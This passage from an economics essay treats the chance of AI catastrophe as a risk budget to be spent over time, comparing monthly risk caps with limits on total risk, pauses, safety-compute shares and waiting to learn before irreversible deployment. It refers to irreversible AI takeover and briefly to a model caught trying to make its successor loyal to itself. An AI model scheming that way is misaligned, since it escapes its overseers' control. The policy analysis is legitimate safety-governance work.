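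With η at 2, better safety almost halves the time the society takes to use half of its allowance, because later progress will need so little risk. With η at 0.5 and κ at 10 per cent or more, there is again no best plan for an endless schedule. Expecting AI to become safer is therefore a reason to save the allowance only if people would still benefit greatly from much faster progress later.

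## The AI Futures monthly cap: a limit on the rate against a limit on the total

A 2026 policy proposal would limit how fast AI companies may take risk, but not the total they may take. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop ways to "pace" the automation of AI research. AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, responded in August with four options for doing this within the United States.

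The simplest option is a temporary halt to improving the most advanced models. Another would set minimum shares of computing power (compute), for example 70 per cent for serving customers and 25 per cent for safety research that companies have to publish. A third would stop companies from using their newest models for AI research until those models are about nine months old. The last is a cap on risk, which would require each company to keep the existential risk it creates below a set level, for example 1 per cent a month. The group considers this option ideal if governments can carry it out well.

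Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk for a coming period, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates. The cap would reward anything that lowers risk. A company that caught a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself could withdraw that model, which would lower risk more than slowing down would. Companies would also have a reason to agree on safer algorithms, even if those were ten times less efficient.

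### Where the 1 per cent comes from

AI Futures Project derives the monthly figure from a total. Its example begins when AI can fully automate coding and ends when AI outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed, this transition takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. With the cap, the United States could lower that chance to around 40 per cent and still stay ahead of China. Split among three companies, that 40 per cent averages roughly 1 per cent a month each.

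The arithmetic works if the period still lasts 18 months. A probability of 40 per cent is a cumulative hazard of 51 points, or 0.95 points a month for each company. But the cap is meant to slow companies down. The group thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, so the United States could stretch the period to about 30 months. The average would then have to fall to 0.57 points a month for each company to keep the total at 40 per cent. The group would also set the monthly maximum above the average, because it expects the early months to be less dangerous. Companies that stayed at the maximum throughout would therefore exceed 40 per cent.

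AI Futures Project admits that even 1 per cent is "enormously high". American aviation rules allow at most a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Spread over a month, 1 per cent is about 14 in a million per hour, which is 14,000 times the aviation limit, and the outcome would be far worse. Yet the group thinks companies may find the limit extremely hard to meet, because their models would be changing so quickly.

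Assessors would also find the cap hard to check. It would require numerical risk estimates, and the group notes that an existing outside assessment of AI companies contains none. It is also unclear what should count as a takeover, since a chief executive might lose the ability to switch off the company's data centre long before anyone dies.

IFP, an American think tank, agrees that these risks are hard to evaluate with existing evidence and proposes a different kind of pacing. The government would identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to be dangerous and set thresholds for them. When a company crossed one, incentives would steer its compute and staff towards safety work or towards wider use of existing AI. Regulators could apply these thresholds without estimating the probability of extinction every month, but the thresholds would not set a limit on that probability.

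### What the cap allows in total

Suppose three companies each take 1 point of hazard a month. Together they use up the 10.5-point example allowance in three and a half months. After 18 months they have taken 54 points, which amounts to a 42 per cent chance of catastrophe, and after 30 months they have taken 90 points, which amounts to 59 per cent. To stay within the allowance for 30 months, each company would have to keep to about 0.12 points a month, roughly an eighth of the proposed cap.

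A monthly cap allows more risk for each additional month a company takes, while a limit on the total stays the same however long the company takes. A strict monthly cap that leads companies to spread the same progress over more months may therefore allow more total risk than a looser one that lets them finish sooner.

The cap does have a practical advantage, since assessors only have to judge the coming period. To enforce a total, they would also need a running account of all earlier risk, and any early mistake would stay in it. A total on its own would also let a company use the whole allowance in a week, leaving no time to discover that the estimates were wrong.

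### The value of a month of delay

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model around the AI Futures example to find out what extra time is worth. In the model, a single lab represents the industry. At full speed, it spends 50 per cent of its compute on making AI more capable, 5 per cent on safety research and 45 per cent on serving customers. Its compute doubles every six months and better models speed up its research, so capability rises slowly for a year and then very fast. In the last three months, capability rises through the upper half of its range, and three quarters of the full-speed hazard occurs.

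Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies all later hazard by e^(−S). It lowers both state risk and transition risk, which contribute equally at full speed. A short pause in development therefore has two effects. If a month of research adds m to the stock of knowledge, it removes about a proportion m of the hazard still ahead, A. Meanwhile, the existing model stays in use, at a hazard of w a month. The net saving from a month of delay is

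mA − w.

Bostrom's launch rule weighs waiting in a similar way, but it also counts lost benefits against waiting. Here, only the hazard of standing still counts against waiting, and Gan reports losses to customers separately.

To find m, Gan treats the fall from 75 to 40 per cent as the result of a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual share. For the pause to have that effect, each month of research must remove 8.3 per cent of all later hazard, so m is about 0.086. The next table applies Gan's formulas to five dates, in points of hazard per month of pause.

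| Start of pause | Later hazard removed (mA) | Hazard of standing still (w) | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 11.9 | 0.2 | 11.7 |
| Month 6 | 11.6 | 0.5 | 11.1 |
| Month 12 | 10.6 | 1.8 | 8.8 |
| Month 15 | 9.0 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| Month 17 | 5.7 | 18.3 | −12.6 |

At the start, a month of delay cuts risk by 11.7 points, more than the whole example allowance. Most of the danger comes late, so during an early delay the existing model is fairly safe to keep using, and new knowledge protects against nearly all the hazard. After month 15.9, a pause does more harm than good because the lab would be waiting with a dangerous model and would have less hazard left to prevent.

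A pause reduces risk more if the lab also moves its capability research compute to safety. Safety research then gets 11 times as much compute but produces knowledge only 2.16 times as fast, because of diminishing returns. With this change, a 12-month pause at the start cuts the risk from 75 to 15 per cent, or 16 points of hazard. By the same formula, the pause would have to last about 14 and a half months to bring the total down to 10 per cent. A pause that long would use up more than the United States' estimated one-year lead.

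These figures depend on uncertain judgments. AI Futures Project says it is highly uncertain about how fast AI will develop and how hard it will be to make safe, and gives the numbers only as an example. Gan calls them judgments rather than estimates. Gan also had to assume how hazard rises with capability, and that the 40 per cent comes from a pause at the start. If the same pause lowered the risk only to 60 per cent, a month of research would remove 3.6 per cent of later hazard, and a month of delay at the start would save 4.8 points instead of 11.7. If the full-speed risk were 25 per cent and research worked equally well, the 12-month pause with extra safety research would leave a risk of about 3 per cent.

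### Keeping one limit and breaking the other

Gan also tests a monthly ceiling of 4.9 points for the whole industry, or 1.6 points for each of three companies. If the companies took that much risk every month for 30 months, the probability of catastrophe would be 77 per cent, but the actual risk depends on how they comply. The next table compares three policies that each delay development by up to a year.

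| Policy | Monthly ceiling | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down on reaching the ceiling | Kept | 64.5% |
| A year of safety research, then normal development with the usual safety share | Broken | 9% |
| A year of safety research, then normal development with all spare compute for safety | Kept | 2% |

The first policy stays within the ceiling but uses nearly ten times the 10 per cent allowance. The lab works at full speed for about 13 months, until the hazard reaches the ceiling, and takes about 20 points of risk in that time. It then slows down to stay at the ceiling for almost 17 months, which adds another 83 points. Without the ceiling, it would have taken 118 points in the last five months. The ceiling therefore spreads most of the late risk over a longer period and removes less than a third of it.

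The second policy exceeds the monthly cap shortly before the end but stays within the 10 per cent allowance. A regulator who cares about the total should greatly prefer it to the first, although only the first complies with the cap.

The ceiling does even worse if safety research is less productive. At half the assumed productivity, the lab has to slow down so much that development takes 25 months longer, and the extra time raises the total risk from 75 to 82 per cent. This assumes that the risk at full speed stays at 75 per cent. If weaker research also raises that risk to 94 per cent, the ceiling lowers the total risk to 88 per cent, but development takes almost 33 months longer.

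AI Futures Project recognises a related weakness in the cap, which rewards companies for keeping near-term risk low but may not give them enough reason to do long-term safety research. In Gan's scenario, a company could ignore the ceiling for the first 13 months, when this research would be most valuable. A limit on total risk would give the company a reason to start at once, because early knowledge lowers the hazard of every later month and makes the allowance last longer.

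### Pause early or slow down late?

AI Futures Project would rather slow down late. It expects going too fast to be most dangerous near the end, and thinks extra time is also more useful then because smarter AI can help with safety research and governance. It criticises fixed compute shares because most of the extra time they provide comes while AI is still relatively weak.

Early pauses do better in Gan's main scenario partly because Gan assumes that a month of safety research is equally productive whenever it happens and that early knowledge works just as well on later models. The next table relaxes both assumptions for a 12-month pause with extra safety research.

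| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge still useful by the end | Best start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk at best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | At once | 14.8% | 14.8% |
| Tripled | All | At once | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| Unchanged | Half | Month 2.1 | 30.6% | 30.6% |
| Tripled | Half | Month 9.2 | 30.2% | 27.1% |

Pausing later is clearly better only if stronger models make safety research more productive and early knowledge also loses much of its value. Even then, waiting until month 9.2 lowers the risk by only three percentage points. If development takes 36 months instead of 18, the best time to start the pause under the same conditions is month 26, and waiting until then lowers the risk by about six points.

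Greater productivity alone is a weak reason to pause later. If it rose tenfold and the full-speed hazard stayed the same, the best time to start the pause under Gan's formula would be about month six, and waiting until then would lower the remaining risk by little more than one percentage point. The gain is small because a year of research at the start already removes most of the later hazard.

The case for acting late is stronger for a gradual slowdown than for a pause. The next table shows how many percentage points each rule takes off the 75 per cent risk when Gan adjusts the rule to use a year of delay. Negative numbers mean the risk rises.

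| Rule | Main scenario | Productivity of safety research triples by the end | Productivity a quarter as high throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum compute shares | 58.6 | 63.2 | 15.3 |
| Pause with extra safety research | 54.8 | 55.3 | 20.8 |
| Pause with all compute serving customers | 12.3 | 13.4 | 6.4 |
| Monthly ceiling | 10.5 | 65.0 | −24.5 |
| Older models for AI research | 6.8 | 18.9 | −12.1 |

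If productivity triples, the ceiling goes from one of the weakest rules to the best. It makes the lab spend its extra months near the end, when research achieves most, and the lab uses the freed compute for safety. AI Futures' preference for slowing late is therefore reasonable if stronger AI makes safety research much more productive. But nobody has measured this, and the ceiling greatly increases risk if research is weak. A regulator who doesn't know which case holds would do better with minimum compute shares or an early pause, which reduce risk in all three columns.

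The two sides also disagree about whether speed affects total transition risk. In Gan's model, it doesn't. If it does, as in some of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, slowing the final rush would prevent more risk than Gan estimates. The lab in Gan's model also slows down by a fixed formula whenever it reaches the ceiling, while AI Futures Project hopes companies would find better ways to comply, such as withdrawing a dangerous model.

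Gan and AI Futures Project disagree less about when to begin. Gan's early pause starts when AI can fully automate coding, and AI Futures Project is confident that strict pacing should begin at about that point, though its members differ on whether to start sooner. The group also accepts that extra time with weaker models could be useful if security is poor, because any models rivals stole would be less capable.

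A monthly ceiling on risk can force a pause to start later than the date that minimises total risk. With tripled productivity and half of early knowledge lost, the best 12-month pause starts in month 9.2 and leaves a total risk of 27 per cent. A ceiling of 15 percentage points a month rules out that pause because it doesn't lower the hazard of the final models enough. The best permitted pause starts in month 13.5 and leaves a total risk of 32 per cent, about five percentage points higher.

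### What a regulator could promise

A government may want to promise to cap monthly hazard, and also to limit delay so that a rival doesn't overtake its companies. Gan works out how productive safety research must be for the government to keep both promises.

Without safety research, the final model's state risk alone would be about 57 times the ceiling of 4.9 points a month, so safety research has to halve the hazard almost six times. At the assumed productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months with all compute devoted to safety research, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. The regulator has 30 months, 18 of normal development and 12 of delay. If research is less than 57 per cent as productive as assumed, even devoting all compute to it for 30 months would not be enough, and no policy can keep both promises.

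A workable plan also needs compute for development. The lab could spend the first year on safety research alone and then follow its original development path a year late. Its compute will have quadrupled by then, so development at the original pace will take only 12.5 per cent of it instead of 50. If the lab spends the rest on safety, it can keep both promises as long as research is at least 69 per cent as productive as assumed. Between 57 and 69 per cent, Gan's results don't show whether any plan would work.

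Under the plan that works even if research is only 69 per cent as productive as assumed, customers receive no services until month 30 and lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years. If the regulator knows that research is at least as productive as assumed, the initial period of safety research can be as short as 7.5 months. The five-year loss is then only 4.1 per cent, although customers still lose about half the value of the first two years. Both plans leave a total risk of about 8 per cent at the lowest productivity for which each is designed, and would fit within the example allowance. Better evidence about productivity could therefore reduce customers' five-year loss by about two thirds.

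These losses depend on how long full-speed development would take. If it took 36 months, customers would lose 43 per cent of five-year services under the more cautious plan, because they would get nothing for the first 48 months.

### Where the compute for safety should come from

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan's related paper, examines whether extra safety research should use compute that now serves customers or compute that now makes AI more capable. Taking it from customers reduces their services immediately but does not delay progress. Taking it from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that becomes free once development is complete.

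Which source involves the smaller loss depends on how much of that freed compute customers could use. In the main scenario, taking compute from customers loses less if they could use more than 63.5 per cent of all compute after development ends, because delay then deprives them of a lot of compute. Below that level, some compute should come from capability research too.

A large research share also favours taking compute from capability research, because losing one percentage point then delays progress less. Above a research share of about 64 per cent, capability research is the better source however much compute customers could use later. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 imply that at least 73 per cent of its compute spending went on something other than paying customers. That suggests capability research should give up some compute, but the figure includes free users and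 internal use, so the research share may be below 64 per cent.

The risk also depends on when the lab does its safety research. Suppose customers give up about two months' worth of the services they would normally receive over the 18 months. If the lab raises safety's share of compute from 5 to 14.8 per cent throughout, the risk falls from 75 to 58 per cent. If it instead starts with more than a third of its compute in safety and reduces that share over time, the risk falls to 51 per cent, and customers give up the same amount. Neither plan delays AI progress. Customers also lose less when safety research is done early, because the lab's compute and models are still relatively modest.

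Even the better plan uses 71 points of hazard, almost seven times the example allowance. The best plan in the paper still leaves a risk of 14.5 per cent, with six times the sacrifice from customers and about five months of delay.

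## An allowance of uncertain size

Every schedule so far depends on the society knowing how much of its allowance is left. That amount is the limit minus the hazard already taken, and both figures are uncertain.

No instrument measures the hazard already taken. The monitoring system that Banerjee and Raju propose, for example, has to infer an AI system's risk from its behaviour. Having survived so far is also only weak evidence that the hazard was low. Suppose people think it equally likely that AI development so far carried 2 points of hazard or 20. The chance of surviving is 98 per cent in the first case and 82 per cent in the second, so having survived raises the probability of the lower figure only from 50 to 54 per cent.

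The limit can also change. A later government might tighten it after learning that a catastrophe would be worse than people thought, or relax it under pressure. Climate scientists have revised the carbon budget several times, and *Extracting Several Resource Deposits of Unknown Size* (Kemp and Long, 2007) notes that oil companies often revise their estimates of reserves.

### Eating a cake of unknown size

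The economist Murray Kemp posed this problem for minerals in 1976, as that of eating a cake without knowing how big it is. Kemp's planner knows only how likely each size is, and follows a plan until the resource suddenly runs out. Let u(x) be the yearly benefit of using the resource at rate x, and P(X) the chance that the stock is larger than X, the amount used so far. The planner maximises

∫ e^(−δt)·P(X(t))·u(x(t)) dt.

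If the stock is known and the benefits of using it don't grow, a planner who discounts uses less every year. According to Kumar (2005), Kemp's *How to eat a cake of unknown size* showed that this need not be true when the stock is unknown. Each tonne extracted rules out some of the smaller possible stocks, and this can be good enough news to justify using more.

Loury (1978), in *The Optimal Exploitation of an Unknown Reserve*, worked out what the planner gains by leaving one more unit in the ground. If the planner is using x units a year when the resource runs out, the extra unit lasts another 1/x years, each giving a benefit of u(x). On the best plan, the marginal benefit today therefore equals the expected discounted value of u(x)/x, the average benefit per unit when the resource runs out. With square-root benefits, the average benefit at any given rate is twice the marginal benefit. A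 planner using the resource at a steady rate should then save more if the end is close enough that discounting removes less than half of the average benefit. Loury's planner learns about the stock only by using it. Loury called leaving out exploration "a regrettable omission".

Loury also showed that the best rate is constant only if the stock's size follows an exponential distribution. The expected remainder of such a stock is the same however much the planner has used. *Optimal depletion of an uncertain stock* (Gilbert, 1979) combined this distribution with constant benefit curvature. Gilbert's planner at first uses less each year than a planner with a known stock equal to the expected size, but eventually uses more.

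We can apply Gilbert's case to the risk allowance. With a discount rate of 5 per cent and a curvature (η) of 0.5, a society with a known allowance of 10.5 points starts by spending 1.05 points a year and then spends less over time. If 10.5 is the expected size instead, the formula gives a constant rate of 0.53 points a year. After 6.9 years, this is higher than the rate for a known allowance. The constant rate is (1 − η) times the starting rate for a known allowance, so with a curvature of 0.9, uncertainty would cut the starting rate by nine tenths.

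This works only for curvatures below 1. At 1 or above, having nothing left is infinitely bad, so the planner would never use more than the amount that is certain to exist.

Kumar extends these results to other distributions. If the stock cannot exceed some maximum, the chance that the next unit is the last usually rises as the planner uses more, and the best rate falls over time. If that chance instead keeps falling, the best rate eventually rises. If curvature is constant and the chance only rises or only falls, uncertainty makes the planner more careful for a limited period at the start, if at all.

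Unlike a mine owner, who learns the size of the deposit by reaching the bottom, a society that reaches the end of its risk allowance notices nothing. It can learn the allowance's size only from better estimates or a decision to change the limit. The allowance therefore resembles a simpler model in which the planner uses some of the resource, learns how much is left, and then uses the rest.

### A two-period example

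Suppose the society has two periods, doesn't discount, and gets a benefit of √x from spending x points in a period. It would split a known allowance of 10 points into 5 and 5. Now suppose the allowance is either 5 or 15 points, with equal odds, and the society finds out which after the first period. The expected size is still 10. The best first-period amount x satisfies

1/√x = ½·1/√(5 − x) + ½·1/√(15 − x),

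which gives about 3.4 points. The society then has either 1.6 or 11.6 points left.

The cut occurs because marginal benefits rise ever faster as the amount left shrinks. One more point is worth about 0.40 to a society with 1.6 points left and 0.15 to one with 11.6, for an average of 0.27. If the society knew it would have 6.6 points left, the average of the two amounts, one more would be worth 0.19. Uncertainty therefore raises the value of a saved point by about 40 per cent.

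With quadratic benefits, the marginal benefit falls in a straight line, so its average over the two cases equals its value at the average amount left. The society therefore has no reason to use less in the first period, and the best first-period amount stays at 5, even though that leaves nothing if the allowance turns out to be small. University of Oslo's *Lecture Note 3* (2016) proves more generally that greater uncertainty lowers first-period use if the marginal benefit curve bends upwards, like the square root's, and raises it if the curve bends downwards. For example, if the benefit is 200x − x³ and the allowance is 8 or 12 points, the best first-period amount rises to 5.2.

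Economists use the term "prudence" for a marginal benefit curve that bends upward. Whether the curve for AI risk has this shape depends on what a society loses when its allowance runs out and it has to stop. If people could live well with existing AI while waiting for safer methods, the last few points of allowance would be worth little more than the others, and there would be little reason to keep a reserve. But if existing systems are also risky to use, the society would need some allowance just to keep using them, and running out would be much worse.

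### When uncertainty encourages faster use

Even a prudent planner may not be cautious if the stock could run out during the first period. In an example from *Uncertainty and Natural Resources* (Emmerling, 2015), the stock is either 0 or 4, with equal odds. A planner who knew the stock was 2, the average, would use 1 in each of two periods. The uncertain planner aims to use 2 in the first period, whatever the exact shape of the benefits. No plan makes any difference if the stock is 0, so the planner plans for a stock of 4. Emmerling calls this the "doomsday anyway effect".

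If the stock is either 2 or 10, a planner with a curvature of 0.1 aims for 5 and risks having nothing left, while one with a curvature of 0.9 stays below 2. By the same reasoning, the quadratic planner with either 5 or 15 points would aim for 7.5 instead of 5, but the square-root planner would stay at 3.4.

The effect depends on the resource physically running out. A miner who tries to dig up 7.5 tonnes from a deposit of 5 gets only 5. But nothing physically stops a society from using 7.5 points of risk when the limit is 5, and it then exceeds the limit by 2.5 points. Emmerling's argument for using more is therefore a poor guide to a risk allowance. In the quadratic example, a society should go beyond 5 points only if the harm from exceeding the limit by one point is smaller than the benefit of the first point of risk.

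Emmerling also claims that, with infinitely many periods and discounting, any risk-averse planner who is uncertain about the size of the stock uses less in almost every period than one who knows it. Gilbert's example contradicts this, because the uncertain planner uses the stock at a constant rate, which must eventually exceed the other planner's rate as that falls towards zero.

Uncertainty about costs can have the opposite effect from uncertainty about size. *Resource Extraction, Uncertainty, and Learning* (Hoel, 1978) describes a mine with two deposits, whose owner must finish the first before learning the size and digging cost of the second. Greater uncertainty about size lowers the second deposit's expected value, so the owner has less reason to reach it soon and works the first more slowly. Greater uncertainty about the digging cost raises that value, because the owner can dig the second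 deposit faster if the cost turns out low and more slowly if it is high. The owner therefore works the first deposit faster.

The expected loss from a catastrophe corresponds to the digging cost, so a society that is unsure how bad a catastrophe would be, but expects to find out, may have a reason to use the first points of its allowance sooner. Hoel finds that changes in uncertainty don't affect early use when they leave total expected welfare the same, and credits Loury with a similar result for uncertainty about the size of the stock.

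### Does caution waste the allowance?

A society that plans for the smallest possible allowance might waste the rest if the true allowance is larger. The next table shows whether this happens with square-root benefits and an allowance of either 5 or 15 points.

| First-period spending | Benefit if the allowance is 5 | Benefit if it is 15 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (plan for 5) | 3.16 | 5.12 | 4.14 |
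| 3.4 (best plan) | 3.11 | 5.25 | 4.18 |
| 5 (plan for 10) | 2.24 | 5.40 | 3.82 |
| 7.5 (plan for 15) | Limit broken | 5.48 | – |

Planning for the worst case reduces the average benefit by only 1 per cent, while planning for the expected size reduces it by almost 9 per cent. The society cannot take back points it has spent, but it can still spend points it saved unnecessarily, although they bring less benefit when it spends them all in the second period.

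The complaint is much stronger if the society never finds out the true size. To be sure of staying within the limit, it would have to spend 2.5 points in each period. If the allowance were really 15, it would get a benefit of 3.16 instead of 5.48, a loss of 42 per cent. Caution is cheap here mainly because the answer arrives in time to use what is left. (Whether to delay a single decision in order to learn is a separate question.)

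Under a firm limit, unlikely possibilities also have a large effect on the best choice. If the chance that the allowance is only 5 points falls from 50 to 10 per cent, the best amount to spend in the first period rises only from 3.4 to 4.7 points. If the society were certain of having 15 points, it would spend 7.5.

It is true that overspending cannot be undone, but a society that overspends and survives has a reason to mind only if it wants to keep its original promise. In that case, it must take no further risks, however valuable they would be.

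### How far AI risk estimates differ

The example's range of 5 to 15 points is narrow compared with published estimates of AI risk. Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent converts to 10.5 to 22.3 points of hazard, and AI Futures Project's estimate of 75 per cent for development at full speed converts to 139. These figures cover different events and periods, so they do not estimate the same quantity. They also leave out people who consider the danger negligible and so have less reason to publish a number.

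Even so, the highest figure is about 13 times the lowest, measured in points of hazard. If a society cannot tell whether a given amount of AI progress carries one unit of hazard or 13, the amount of progress its allowance permits is uncertain by the same factor. The next table shows how this uncertainty would affect the two-period example, with square-root benefits and an average of 10 points in every row. Each point now stands for the amount of AI progress that carries one point of hazard on the society's central estimate.

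| Possible allowance, equal odds | Best first-period amount under a firm limit | Best plan for ore that simply runs out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 for certain | 5 | 5 |
| 6.5 or 13.5 (Hinton's range) | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 5 or 15 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 1.4 or 18.6 (a factor of 13) | 1.1 | 9.3 |

With the widest range, a society that insists on keeping its limit cuts the amount it spends in the first period by almost four fifths. A mine owner with the same benefits would plan as if the deposit were the larger of the two possible sizes. AI forecasters therefore disagree widely enough that the difference between a limit and a physical stock matters more than the exact shape of the benefits.

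Past risk may make the problem worse. Suppose a society's best estimate is that it has used 3 of its 10.5 points, but the true figure could be up to 3.6 times higher or lower. It may then have used anywhere from 0.8 to 10.8 points, again about a 13-fold range. At the top of that range it has already exceeded its limit, so it could not be sure of complying even if it took no further risk.

A society could instead apply the limit to its average estimate. If it gave equal weight to 2 and 20 points of hazard, it would estimate about a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. It would not have to satisfy every forecaster, but a high forecast can make up most of the average even when the society thinks it unlikely. If a society gives the 75 per cent forecast a one in eight chance of being right, and otherwise expects a risk of 1 per cent, its average is slightly above 10 per cent. To proceed under a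 10 per cent limit, it would need to be nearly 90 per cent confident that the high forecast is wrong.

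## Irreversible deployment and the value of waiting for information

A society that doesn't know how much of its risk allowance a new AI system will use can deploy the system at once or first try to find out. Waiting delays the system's benefits. But if the society cannot withdraw the system later, anything it learns after deployment comes too late to affect the decision.

Economists first studied this choice for land. *Mining with Environmental Risk* (Costello and Kolstad, 2015) traces the theory partly to a plan to dam the Snake River in Idaho. The dam's expected benefits exceeded its expected costs, but nobody knew how much people would later value the valley, and building the dam would have ruled out preserving it. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in an article from the same year, showed that a positive expected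 net benefit does not by itself justify building at once in such a case, because waiting to learn more before deciding may be better. This is true even for a risk-neutral society, which cares only about the average outcome.

### A system that uses 1 point or 7

Suppose that deploying an AI system uses either 1 or 7 points of the risk allowance, with equal odds, and that the society values each point at one unit of benefit. This value includes everything the society loses by using a point, including the expected loss from a catastrophe. The system yields 1 unit of benefit in the first year and 4 in later years. Deployment is permanent, and we ignore discounting.

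| Plan | Result if it uses 1 point | Result if it uses 7 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 4 | −2 | 1 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, deploy | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Wait a year, learn the answer, deploy only if it uses 1 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |

Deploying now has a positive expected value, so it would pass a simple cost-benefit test, but waiting to learn is worth 1.5. Waiting leaves the society 1 unit worse off if the system turns out to use 1 point, and 2 units better off if it uses 7.

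Half the time, the system will turn out to have been fairly safe, and the year's delay will have gained nothing. That doesn't make the delay a mistake, because nobody could have known this when the society chose to wait.

### Quasi-option value and the gain from waiting

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the original model in two periods. Let B(1, θ) be the second-period benefit of having deployed and B(0, θ) the benefit of not having deployed, where θ is whatever the society doesn't yet know. If the society waits and learns θ, it can choose the better option in each case. If it waits and learns nothing, it has to choose the option that is better on average. The quasi-option value is the difference:

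E[max{B(0, θ), B(1, θ)}] − max{E[B(0, θ)], E[B(1, θ)]}.

The quasi-option value is never negative, because someone who receives information can always ignore it. In the example, the first term is 1.5 and the second is 0, so the quasi-option value is 1.5.

The quasi-option value is what learning is worth to a society that has already decided to wait. It leaves out what the society gives up by waiting, so it is larger than the advantage of waiting over deploying now, which is only 0.5. The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck use a different "option value" for business investments, which subtracts this loss and is 0.5 here. Fisher argued that the two concepts were equivalent, but Mensink and Requate found flaws in the proof in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* (2005).

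Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives the exact rule for using the quasi-option value in a decision. The society should wait if

quasi-option value + simple option value > net present value.

The net present value is the value of deploying now relative to never deploying. The simple option value is what the chance to deploy later would be worth without any new information. It is zero in the example, so the rule compares 1.5 with 1.

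If later benefits are 4.5 units instead of 4, deploying now is worth 1.5, waiting without learning 0.5, and waiting to learn 1.75. The quasi-option value is 1.25, which is less than the net present value of 1.5, so an official who compared only these two figures would deploy too early. Adding the simple option value of 0.5 to the quasi-option value gives 1.75, which exceeds 1.5, so the official would correctly wait.

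### When deploying at once is better

Small changes to the example can reverse the result.

| Change to the example | Deploy now | Wait to learn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.5 |
| Tests expose only half of dangerous systems | 1 | 0.75 |
| First-year benefit is 2 units | 2 | 1.5 |
| Older systems use 0.6 points during the wait | 1 | 0.9 |
| 40% chance that the delay becomes permanent | 1 | 0.9 |
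| Society can withdraw a dangerous system after it has used 1 point | 2 | 1.5 |

If tests never flag a safe system as dangerous, they have to detect at least two thirds of dangerous ones to justify the year's wait. That is a high standard for tests of whether people could lose control of an AI system. In Bostrom's launch decision, by contrast, waiting can make a launch safer even if nobody learns anything about the risk.

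Two of the changes make delay partly irreversible. The OECD points out that a policy's costs, as well as its benefits, may be irreversible. Its example of an irreversible cost is spending on equipment with only one use, such as a fishing fleet. A society that scraps a fleet to protect fish stocks cannot easily recover the money it spent on the boats if the stocks turn out to be healthy. The prospect of learning more can then be a reason to delay the protective measure instead of the harmful activity.

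Delaying an AI system might use up some of the risk allowance, because the system would have replaced more dangerous ones. People the system could have saved might also die. A temporary ban might outlast the reasons for it, and in the example a one in three chance of this is enough to cancel the advantage of waiting. Waiting is therefore justified only if the irreversible losses from deploying too early, weighted by their probability, are larger than those from waiting, and showing that deployment is irreversible doesn't establish this.

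### Why waiting can cost little under a fixed allowance

Costello and Kolstad argue that information is an especially strong reason to wait when the resource is exhaustible. In their fable, a kingdom has a gold deposit that would bring a profit of 50 billion. There is a 1 per cent chance that mining it would cause 51 billion of environmental damage, and nobody will know for decades whether it would. One adviser compares expected costs and benefits and recommends mining now. Another considers the value of learning but thinks it too small and too distant to matter. Costello and Kolstad side with a third, who recommends waiting.

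Under Hotelling's rule, selling the gold later has the same present value as selling it now, so delay alone loses nothing. Mining now is worth 50 billion minus an expected 0.51 billion of damage, or 49.49 billion. Waiting for the answer is worth at least 99 per cent of 50 billion, or 49.5 billion, which is slightly better, by at least 0.01 billion.

The same can be true of a risk allowance. On the best schedule, postponing the last bit of hazard sacrifices almost no benefit, so even weak evidence about how dangerous it is would be worth waiting for. This applies only to uses of AI that are barely worth their risk. Delaying a system still sacrifices a lot if its benefits are much larger than those its share of the allowance would bring elsewhere, as with the system in the example that has a first-year benefit of 2.

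### Adopting AI one sector at a time

The example allows only full deployment or none. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) shows that some of the usual conclusions change when development can be partial. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies partial adoption of AI in an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster.

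The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster comes, the society wants to switch back, but some of the sectors that have adopted the technology cannot. The harm in those sectors is proportional to the technology's productivity, because a more capable technology is also more capable when people misuse it. A sector should adopt the new technology when

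extra output now > yearly chance of disaster × chance of being stuck × loss from being stuck.

Each year without a disaster makes the society more confident that there won't be one. In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, a disaster initially has a 20 per cent chance of ever happening, and if one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. The probability falls to 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster and to 3 per cent after 40. If a disaster happened, half of the sectors using the technology would be stuck with it, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output.

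Acemoglu and Lensman consider a case where the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year and the discount rate is 4 per cent. They find that full adoption of the new technology should take about 40 years if it improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 per cent.

| Adoption on the best plan | New technology improves by 2.6% a year | By 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| First sector | Year 18 | Year 9 |
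| Half of all sectors | Year 35 | Year 48 |
| All sectors | Year 43 | Year 59 |

The faster-growing technology is adopted sooner because it soon produces much more than the old one. It then spreads more slowly for two reasons. The damage from a disaster grows as fast as the technology, so a sector that cannot switch back loses more. Faster growth also makes the far future more important relative to the next few years, so a short delay matters less.

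The second effect is very large in this example. When damage grows by 3.8 per cent a year and the society discounts by 4 per cent, damage a century from now counts almost as much as damage today. With the faster technology, the present value of the net loss in a stuck sector with the highest damage is seven times as high as with the slower one. If we raise only the discount rate, to 5 per cent, full adoption takes 32 years for the faster technology and 36 for the slower one. The surprising result therefore holds here only because growth is so close to the discount rate.

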